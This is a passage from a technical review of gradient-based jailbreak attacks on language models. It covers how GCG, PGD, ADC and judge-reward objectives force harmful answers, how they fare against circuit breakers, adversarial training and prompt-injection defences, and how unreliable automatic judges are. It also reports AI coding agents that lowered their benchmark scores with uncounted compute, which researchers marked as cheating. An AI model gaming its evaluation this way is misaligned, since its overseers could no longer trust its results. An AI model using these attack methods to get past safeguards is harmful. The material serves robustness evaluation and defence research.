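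It is harder to tell why exponentiated gradient descent had trouble on Llama 2. Its median loss fell to almost zero within 200 steps on every model, yet only 20.5% of the attacks on Llama 2 succeeded. If the plotted loss was for mixtures of tokens, rounding error could explain the difference. If it was for real text, then Llama 2 was often likely to begin with the target words but still did not go on to give a harmful answer.

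## 2024 to 2026: failures of the objective on harder-tuned models

An attack that minimises the target loss can fail in two ways. In a search failure, it never finds tokens that make the target opening likely. In an objective failure, the model begins with the target opening but then refuses, changes the subject or gives a harmless answer. A better optimiser can fix only search failures.

### Telling the two failures apart

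An evaluator can distinguish them by comparing the final loss on real tokens with a judge's verdict on the response.

| Final loss | Judge's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | Harmless | Search failure |
| Low | Harmless | Objective failure |
| Low | Harmful | The attack worked as planned |
| High | Harmful | The model complied in other words |

The loss has to be summed over the target tokens, because the average per token can be low even when the whole target is unlikely. With 15 target tokens and an average loss of 0.2, the total is 3, which gives the target a probability of only about 5%. A high loss doesn't show that better tokens exist. Carlini and colleagues could establish that better tokens existed only because they had built test cases with known solutions.

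In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 more than 60% likely to begin with the target opening, but the answer that followed was harmless and almost mocking in tone.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how common each kind of failure is. They ran GCG with its usual kind of target on 50 harmful requests, four times per model. A judge model then sorted the responses, counting an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. The table gives the percentages for 20-token suffixes.

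| Model | Success | Outright refusal | Incomplete answer | Unfaithful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The models have similar success rates but fail for different reasons. Llama 2 mostly refused, which suggests the search had failed. Gemma 2 rarely refused, and usually gave an answer that was off topic or unrealistic. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens, which tends to lower the final loss, doubled the success rate on Llama 2 to 26.1%. On the other three models, the rate changed by less than four percentage points.

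Zhu and colleagues also simulated a perfect search by writing the target opening into the model's response, which brings the loss to zero. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate did not rise significantly. In a similar test, Qi and colleagues had obtained harmful continuations more than half the time, but they supplied the first tokens of an actual harmful answer rather than a generic opening.

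A poorly chosen target can also make the search fail. Llama 3 rarely starts an answer with "Sure" but often starts with "Here", and Zhu and colleagues got lower losses and more successes when they changed the target to match. Their full method selects an opening for each model and request that the model is already fairly likely to produce and that tends to lead to a complete answer. With a single opening chosen this way, GCG's success rate rose to 24.0% on Llama 2, 54.6% on Llama 3, 45.0% on Llama 3.1 and 42.0% on Gemma 2. The same judge model helped choose the openings and scored the results, which could exaggerate the gains, but the improvements were also large when measured with three other judges.

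Judges often count failures of the objective as successes. On 800 responses that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand, existing judges never passed outright refusals, but they often passed incomplete and unfaithful answers. For Gemma 2, they reported a success rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. All three existing judges marked one response as harmful even though, after beginning with the target words, it gave gardening advice because the model had taken the word "plant" literally.

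### HarmBench's comparison of attacks

*HarmBench* compared 18 attack methods on 33 models in early 2024. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of the four gradient methods discussed earlier on the benchmark's 200 standard requests, and the rate with no attack.

| Model | No attack | PEZ | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
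| Llama 2, 13B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 36.0 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 13.5 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 9.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 56.0 | 83.5 |
| Baichuan 2, 7B | 14.0 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 64.0 | 80.5 |
| Mistral, 7B | 46.0 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 88.0 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 83.0 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| R2D2, 7B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PEZ scored 79.6% on Zephyr, below the 83.0% for sending the request alone. Zephyr's developers had tuned it to be helpful, not to refuse. On Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen, PEZ and GBDA also did no better than the request alone. They did help on Baichuan 2 and Mistral, but *HarmBench* has no control with random suffixes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the optimisation.

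GCG's success rate on Llama 2 did not fall as model size increased, even though the largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest. *HarmBench* found the same across six model families. Success rates varied little within a family but widely between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

*HarmBench* also found that success rates measured by checking for refusal phrases could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model generated. A longer response is more likely to contain one of these phrases. Earlier studies had used different lengths, so *HarmBench* fixed the length at 512 tokens and used a trained judge.

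### Training a model against GCG

The last model in the table, R2D2, comes from *HarmBench*'s experiment in adversarial training. GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, which was too long to start afresh at every training step, so the developers kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, they improved eight of them with five steps of GCG, then trained the model to make the target openings less likely and a refusal more likely. They restarted a fifth of the pool every 50 steps and mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 chips.

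GCG never succeeded against the finished model on the standard requests. GCG's loss stayed high, so the failure was in the search. GCG succeeded 90.5% of the time against Zephyr, which was built from the same base model without this training.

R2D2 still gave harmful answers to most requests when the attacks were written in ordinary prose. TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the prompts, succeeded on 76.5% of requests to R2D2 and 83.0% of requests to Zephyr. PAIR, a similar method, succeeded on 57.5% and 70.0%.

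Resistance to GCG therefore shows that the training made GCG's targets hard for it to reach. It doesn't show that the model has learned to recognise harmful requests in general, or that no suffix works. ADC+ and random search with a hand-written prompt both later found suffixes that worked.

This may be partly because R2D2's training directly penalises the target openings. A model can learn to avoid those openings and still comply with different wording, and an attack that optimises for the same openings would not reveal this. *HarmBench* recommends training against several different kinds of attack.

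### Optimising a judge's score

Geisler and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed opening with an objective closer to what the attacker wants. For an input x, let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y, and let R(y) be a judge's score for how harmful that answer is, between 0 and 1. The attack tries to maximise the expected score

J(x) = Σᵧ p(y | x) R(y).

There are far too many possible answers to add up. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

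∇J(x) = Σᵧ p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x).

This is again an average over the model's own answers, which the attacker can estimate from a small sample. The judge only has to supply scores, so the attacker needs no gradient through it. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called REINFORCE.

To reduce noise, the attack subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score. Suppose three sampled answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45 and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The search tries to make the answer with the positive weight more likely and the other two less likely. If every answer is harmless, a small correction makes the attack try to make all of them less likely.

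A safety-tuned model refuses at the start of the search, so sampling alone would give the attack nothing to reinforce. Geisler and colleagues therefore include the usual affirmative opening as if the model had produced it. They also include one random answer, the model's most probable answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far, if there is one. The ordinary target loss is the special case in which the fixed opening is the only answer and its score is 1.

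In one run on Llama 3, a randomly sampled answer was harmful at step 7, and the most probable answer became harmful at step 17. After that, the fixed affirmative opening became less likely again, even though the attack was working.

Geisler and colleagues tested the new objective in both GCG and PGD without retuning either optimiser. The table gives success rates in per cent on *HarmBench*'s standard requests.

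| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |

The fixed opening had clearly limited GCG on all three models. On Llama 2, PGD gained only 5 points while GCG gained 24, so PGD's main problem there was probably the search.

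The two optimisers ran for their usual number of steps, but each step took longer because the model had to generate answers for the judge to score. The extra time doesn't explain the gain on Llama 3, where the new objective beat ordinary GCG at most time limits, even though Geisler and colleagues let GCG run for ten times its usual number of steps.

A more serious concern is that GCG optimised the score of the same judge used to measure the attack's success, so some of its gain may come from answers that this judge wrongly scores as successes. PGD used a different judge during the search, so its gains are better evidence. Geisler and colleagues looked through random examples and saw no systematic problem.

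*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how well a judge called JailJudge ranked harmful responses from Llama 3.1 above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.64 on responses to ordinary GCG and 0.48 on responses to the reward-based version. Another judge had already flagged all of these responses, which makes the task harder, and Geisler and colleagues used a different judge from JailJudge. The result suggests that automatic scores for the reward-based attack need human checks, but we can't use it to estimate how much too high the 73% is.

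Geisler and colleagues also varied the objective in the two steps where GCG uses it, first to shortlist token swaps and then to choose among them after exact evaluation. On Llama 3, choosing among random swaps with the judge-based objective beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Shortlisting swaps with the gradient improved the results further, and the gradient of the old target loss was good enough for this. So the objective mattered most in choosing which swap to keep after exact evaluation.

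### Circuit breakers

The new objective also helped against the circuit-breaker defence. On Llama 3 with this defence, GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the fixed opening and 23% with the judge's score. The optimiser was the same, so part of the defence's apparent strength against GCG came from a weakness in the old objective. The defence still gave considerable protection, since the new objective succeeded 73% of the time on Llama 3 without it.

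Geisler and colleagues also report a rate of 50%, but only for requests on which they had already succeeded against the undefended model. They started those searches from the harmful answers that model had given. The defended model's responses often broke down into repetition towards the end, so some of the answers that the judge counted as harmful may have been of little use.

Even 23% is a poor measure of the model's limits, because embedding attacks, which don't have to end in real tokens, had reached 100% against the same defence.

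### GCG on newer and larger models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried GCG on three newer models. The largest was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, in per cent.

| Model | No refusal phrase | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as judge, coding requests |
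|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Phrase matching added about 30 percentage points on the two small models. It failed completely on GPT-OSS-20B because the model's written reasoning rarely contains the listed phrases.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, perhaps because the loss is harder to minimise. But the three models come from different developers, who trained them differently, and *HarmBench* found no effect of size within families. GCG also tested only 20,000 candidates (100 per step for 200 steps), about 8% of the usual 256,000. That may have been enough for a model with half a billion parameters but far too few for GPT-OSS-20B. The 4.0% success rate comes from one small search and doesn't by itself show whether the search or the objective failed.

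The success rate on GPT-OSS-20B also depended on the kind of request, and was three times as high for harmful coding tasks as for the standard requests. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning includes a check for harm, and that harmful intent is harder to recognise in code.

### The position of the tokens

Most GCG experiments put the optimised tokens after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, also optimised tokens placed before it, using 100 requests and GPT-4 as judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, tokens before the request succeeded 60% of the time and tokens after it 45%. On Mistral, tokens after the request did better, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 71% for tokens before it. They also did slightly better on Llama 2, Vicuna and a DeepSeek model.

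Eddoubi and colleagues then moved the finished tokens to the other side of the request without optimising them again, and counted a success in either position. On Vicuna, the success rate for tokens optimised in front of the request rose from 83% to 99%. The gain was larger when they transferred attacks between models. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when either position counted.

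Two attempts always do at least as well as one, so these increases aren't due to position alone. A second attempt at the original position, with a new suffix, would have separated the effect of position from the effect of the extra attempt. Still, a test that fixes the position can miss inputs that work, and no position was best for every model.

### Where gradient shortlists fail

Some newer methods try to improve the search by replacing the gradient shortlist. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gradient's linear estimates become too noisy on well-defended models and demanding targets. Its method, GCD, takes candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Like GCG, it then computes the exact target loss for each candidate and keeps the best one.

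On Llama-3-8B, GCD's lowest loss averaged 0.073 and GCG's averaged 0.288. These figures are probably averages per token, because Turbal and colleagues say that GCG's loss was too high to produce the target reliably. For a target of 15 tokens, 0.288 per token would mean a probability of about 1%. If 0.288 were the total loss, the target would be about 75% likely in a typical run, and GCG's failures would mostly be failures of the objective.

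GCD made the model produce the exact target on all 48 test requests, and *HarmBench*'s judge rated 85% of the final answers as harmful. The other 15% were failures of the objective, because the model produced the target but its answer was not judged harmful. A reduced version of GCD, which could not fill in the unfinished parts of a prompt before testing it, made the model produce the exact target only 42% of the time. The judge still rated 65% of the answers as harmful, so the model must often have complied in different wording.

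The attack needed exact evaluation to choose among the diffusion model's suggestions. When Turbal and colleagues picked among them at random instead, the average lowest loss rose to 2.276 and the attack never produced the target.

GCG succeeded on none of the 48 requests in the main comparison, but GCD had several advantages besides its shortlist. GCD generated a whole prompt of 80 tokens, and other models scored a pool of successful prompts and selected the final one. Each method had at most an hour per request, on a version of Llama 3 with its weights compressed to 4 bits. On the uncompressed model, GCG succeeded 25% of the time. Turbal and colleagues suspect that compression makes the gradient less accurate. Compression may also have slowed each step, leaving GCG fewer steps within the hour.

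The prompts that GCD finds are readable, which weakens an older defence, the perplexity filter. One such filter cut GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 69% to zero, but it didn't reduce GCD's success rate on any model. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that these filters worked partly because the optimisers of the time were weak.

### Low success rates as evidence for a defence

If an attack rarely succeeds against a defended model, the model may be robust, the search may have stalled, the objective may have favoured harmless answers, the budget may have been too small, or the judge may have missed real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three general-purpose language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. At those rates, if an attack succeeded on 50 of 100 requests,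 these judges would find between 3 and about 33 of the successes.

Judges can mislead in the other direction when an attack makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and needs only one response that the judge calls harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for the share of flagged responses that people considered harmless.

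An evaluator can test these explanations separately. Running the same attack on the model without the defence shows whether the search works in that setting. Writing the target opening into the response roughly shows what a perfect search would achieve with that objective. If the success rate is still rising when the attack stops, the budget was too small. People can check the judge by labelling a sample of the responses, including some that the judge classified as harmless. Even if these checks find no problem, another kind of attack may succeed, as TAP did on R2D2. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Stronger attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

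## 2026: thirty-three methods compared at equal compute

Most of the comparisons so far gave the competing methods different amounts of computation, different numbers of free tokens or different measures of success. *Claudini* removes most of these differences. The researchers collected 33 methods from 2019 to 2026 and gave them one task on five open-weight models, which was to choose 15 tokens that make the model output a random string of 10 tokens. Each run had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. (Exponentiated gradient descent is on the list of methods, but the table of results has no row for it.)

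### Counting operations

The researchers estimate computation from the model's size. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and a backward pass takes another 4N. For a method that never computes a gradient, they count only the forward passes.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens of input and output combined, ignoring any fixed markers, one forward pass takes 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The budget therefore covers about 286,000 forward passes. The table shows what the budget would cover for each method at its original settings.

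| Method | Work in one step | Cost in forward passes | Steps within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, one swap at a time | One exact test | 1 | 286,000 |
| GCG, 512 candidates | 512 exact tests and one gradient | 515 | 555 |
| ADC, 16 starting points | One gradient and one exact test per starting point | 64 | about 4,460 |

The original GCG experiments ran for 500 steps and the original ADC experiments for up to 5,000, so the budget is roughly what both methods were designed for. The same budget allows more passes through a smaller model. A model with 2 billion parameters gets 3.5 times as many, which may be one reason most methods reached their lowest losses on Gemma-2-2B.

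The figure of 4N comes from training, where the backward pass also computes a gradient for every weight. An attack needs only the gradient for the input, which takes about half as much compute, so the count is too high for methods that use gradients. The error is small for GCG, which computes one gradient for every 512 exact tests, but the count could overstate the compute used by ADC or projected gradient descent (PGD) by about a third.

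Methods that use the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time, since PGD on a single request may leave most of a chip idle. An attacker short on time might therefore rank the methods differently.

### Why the targets were random

The target in this task is a random string of tokens, so a safety-tuned model has nothing harmful to refuse. The model gives the string a low probability only because it isn't sensible text. Differences in loss should therefore come mainly from the optimisers. The task also needs no judge, because the result is the loss on the exact string. The final tests used strings that were not used to develop the attacks.

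The researchers removed most components that only make sense for jailbreaks, such as hand-written prompts, terms that discourage refusals, and extra weight on the first word of the answer. Some methods therefore lost the parts that had made them successful. PRS, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, lost its prompt and its ready-made starting suffixes.

In this comparison, the reward-based version of GCG used the share of output tokens that matched the target as its reward, instead of a judge's score. The targets were random strings, which a sampled answer will almost never match at any position, so this reward probably gave the search very little guidance. The method's average loss was 15.97, one of the worst in the comparison, although it had doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 when it used a judge. The researchers warn that a low rank here doesn't mean a method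 is a weak jailbreak.

### Results with the original settings

The table gives the average loss over the five models for the main methods. Lower is better.

| Method | How it searches | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with I-GCG's gradient scaling | Gradient shortlist over all positions, exact tests | 3.23 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist over all positions, exact tests | 4.43 |
| PGD | Gradient descent on mixtures | 4.44 |
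| ADC | Gradient descent on mixtures | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient shortlist at one position, exact tests | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Gradient descent on mixtures | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Gradient descent on a continuous copy | 11.21 |
| PRS | Random search | 12.33 |
| RAILS | Random search | 13.01 |

These losses are averages per target token, but the target loss defined at the start of the report is a sum. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 84 for each token, 9.24 to 1 in 10,000, and 13.01 to 1 in 450,000. A model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4.

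To be sure of producing a 10-token string, an attack needs an average loss of about 0.07 or less per token. No method came close to that across the five models, so the ranking mostly measures progress towards the target string rather than success in producing it.

The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG is consistent with the finding of Zou and colleagues that searching all positions at once helps, and this comparison involves no judgement about harm. Repeated candidates may again have handicapped AutoPrompt, as they probably did in 2023, but they are unlikely to explain such a wide gap alone. ARCA, which averages gradients over random tokens, came between the two at about 7.1.

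Every method that beat PGD with its original settings was a variant of GCG. Several of these variants change how the gradient is computed or used. MAC, which averages the gradient over successive steps, scored 3.85, and MC-GCG, which combines several good swaps into one change, scored 3.88. Gradient scaling, the first of I-GCG's two adjustments, gave the best result. The second adjustment scored 4.92 on its own, slightly worse than ordinary GCG, although Li and colleagues had found that each adjustment helped by itself in their jailbreak experiments.

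Faster-GCG did surprisingly badly, scoring about 10.8. It penalises swaps between tokens with distant embeddings, and *Faster-GCG* had reported that it did at least as well as GCG on Llama-2. The size of the penalty has to suit the scale of a model's embeddings, so perhaps the published value worked badly on some of these models, but no explanation for the poor score has been tested.

### The near tie between GCG and two relaxations

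GBDA and PEZ did badly again. On Llama-2, GBDA ended at 12.15 and PEZ at 10.86, no better than giving every token the same probability. PGD and ADC are also relaxations, but they finished within 0.04 of GCG. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the standard deviations for a single method on a single model are mostly above 1. The belief that gradient descent can't handle tokens rests largely on the results of GBDA and PEZ.

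The old belief is therefore too broad, because gradient descent on mixtures can compete with GCG with the same compute, at least when the method pushes the mixtures towards single tokens and tests the rounded text as it goes, as PGD and ADC do. The details of a relaxation evidently matter more than the decision to use one, since relaxations also took the last two places, with 16.48 for Reg-Relax, which uses a regularisation term, and 17.77 for COLD-Attack, which takes noisy gradient steps on token scores.

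The averages also hide large differences between models. Here are the results on four of the five.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 3.64 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 2.57 |

ADC nearly solved the task on Gemma-2-2B, where each target token had a typical probability of 76%, but was far behind on Llama-2. Hu and colleagues had found the same weakness with exact strings. The 33 methods don't include ADC+, their hybrid of ADC and GCG, so we don't know whether it would have beaten both here.

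PGD did slightly better than GCG on Llama-2, although in 2025 it had produced only about half as many successful jailbreaks as GCG on that model. This may be partly because PGD used far less compute than GCG in the 2025 experiment. If PGD optimised one suffix at a time in the new test, the budget would have allowed around 71,000 steps instead of 5,000. The tasks also differ, so the difference in compute is only a plausible explanation.

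### Random search on two kinds of target

RAILS ranked near the bottom of this comparison, although Nurlanov and colleagues had found that its basic search jailbroke Llama-2 about as well as GCG with an equal budget. On the same model in *Claudini*, RAILS ended with a loss of 11.11 and GCG with 4.15.

The two studies measured different things. Nurlanov and colleagues concluded that simple local search minimises the target loss as effectively as a gradient method, but they measured the number of harmful answers. The loss only loosely predicts harmful answers, so two methods can reach very different losses and still produce similar numbers of harmful answers.

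The number of suffixes that work probably matters too. Few suffixes will produce an exact random string, but many may lead the model to answer a request, since a request can be answered in many ways. An affirmative opening is also ordinary text, so the model already gives it a far higher probability than ten unrelated tokens. Swaps that lower the loss are therefore probably rarer for random strings, and a gradient shortlist should help most there. This is an inference from the two results, as neither study counted working suffixes or measured how many swaps lowered the loss.

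RAILS's original loss may also help explain its low rank. It applies a large fixed penalty to every target token after the first one that the model's most probable output gets wrong. With a random target, the first error is usually at the first token, so progress on the other nine would not reduce the penalty. It isn't clear whether the comparison kept this loss. PRS used the ordinary loss over all ten tokens and scored only a little better, so the loss can't be the main problem.

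RAILS also couldn't benefit from its judge-based final selection step, because the only goal here was a low loss on one string.

### Tuning the old methods

All of these results used settings close to the published ones. The researchers then tuned 25 of the methods automatically, with 100 trials each, and tested the 12 best on new strings. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost exactly the loss of the best GCG variant with its original settings. Better settings therefore helped GCG about as much as the most successful published change to its algorithm.

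This casts some doubt on many earlier claims of progress. If a new attack beats GCG run with its 2023 settings, the gain may come only from better tuning. The researchers ask anyone who proposes a new attack to tune the older methods as carefully as the new one. The published changes still have some value, because the best tuned method reached 2.51, well ahead of tuned GCG.

Tuning raised ADC's average loss from 4.47 to 6.03. Its loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose on the other four models, including from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2. The gradient-scaling variant of GCG also improved on Qwen, from 4.05 to 2.47, but barely changed or got slightly worse on the other models. The tuned settings for both methods seem to fit Qwen in particular. GCG itself improved on every model, which suggests that its settings carry over more easily from one model to another.

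The budget of 10¹⁷ operations covers one run but not the earlier tuning trials. An evaluator can spread the compute used for tuning over many attacks on the same kind of model, but not if they need only a single suffix.

### Algorithms written by AI agents

The researchers also had AI coding agents look for better attacks. An agent received the code for the existing methods and a script that measured the loss within a fixed budget. In each round it studied earlier methods and results, designed, coded and tested a new optimiser, and saved the result. The best algorithm that the agent Claude Code developed on random targets had an average loss of 1.85.

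| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Best agent-written algorithm | 0.72 | 4.17 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |

The agents' strongest algorithms build on ADC. Claude Code took ADC's gradient descent on increasingly sparse mixtures and added I-GCG's gradient scaling, which Li and colleagues had used only to rank token swaps. A second agent, running on Kimi K2.6, combined the same two techniques in a separate run. Apart from their settings, the only difference between the two versions is that one sums the losses from the parallel starting points and the other averages them, which amounts to a change of step size.

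The agents combined two ideas published in 2024 and adjusted the settings. The researchers say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They regard this result as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because every experiment had to be a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas and look at why a run failed.

About two-thirds of the new algorithm's total lead over tuned GCG comes from Qwen2.5-7B, the model the agents were working with. The algorithm also led by a wide margin on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which the agents had never used, so overfitting doesn't explain the whole lead.

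Llama-2 is the exception. All but one of the agents' algorithms that the researchers tested on it scored 4.17 or worse, no better than GCG with its original settings and well behind tuned GCG at 3.05. The other, an early version based on GCG, scored 3.97. ADC was already weak on Llama-2, and the algorithms derived from it seem to share that weakness. On this model, exact tests of single swaps still work better than gradient descent on mixtures, whether people or agents design the algorithm.

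Progress on random strings carried over to an attack with a practical goal. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-70B to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The agents had developed their algorithms on random targets and other models, but the algorithms still made this model obey a hidden instruction to print one harmless word in 100% of cases. The best earlier automated method reached 82%. The researchers fed tokens directly to the model and didn't check that the text would split into the same tokens again, so some of these attacks might fail if a person typed them. The agents' algorithms also beat existing methods against an open-weight safety classifier.

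### The solution the optimisers missed

Some agents lowered their scores without improving the search. They tried many random starting points and kept the best, or started a run from the best suffix found in an earlier run. Both tricks use computation that the budget doesn't count, and the researchers marked these versions as cheating. Starting from an earlier suffix is reasonable for a real attacker, as the work on warm starts had shown, but it makes a comparison at equal compute meaningless.

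One agent found that it could start the search from the target text itself, a shortcut that needed no extra computation. The attacker has 15 free tokens and the target has 10, so the target fits inside the input, and language models readily repeat text from their input. With this starting point, the loss on new strings fell to 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B, which corresponds to a typical probability of 96% for each token and about 67% for the whole string.

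On the same model, GCG had ended at a loss of 7.62, PGD at 7.12 and ADC at 8.62. But a typical target had a nearly perfect input that anyone could have written down without a search, so these losses don't measure how hard it is to force random strings out of Qwen. The result resembles the brute-force test of Carlini and colleagues, in which ARCA and GBDA missed inputs that the researchers knew existed, but here the failure extends to the methods that replaced them.

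A search could plausibly miss the copy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random 15-token suffix contains a given 10-token string with a probability of about 5 in 10⁴⁵. The search would have to build the string one token at a time, and a few scattered target tokens may do little to make the model start repeating the target. If so, most single swaps towards the copy would bring almost no reward, and neither the gradient nor the exact tests would rank them highly. The results don't test this explanation directly.

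The shortcut is less relevant to jailbreaks, because a safety-tuned model may refuse to repeat a harmful text that it would otherwise copy. It also depends on the rules of the task. When Jones and colleagues tested ARCA in 2023, they ruled out copying by not letting the prompt share any token with the output.
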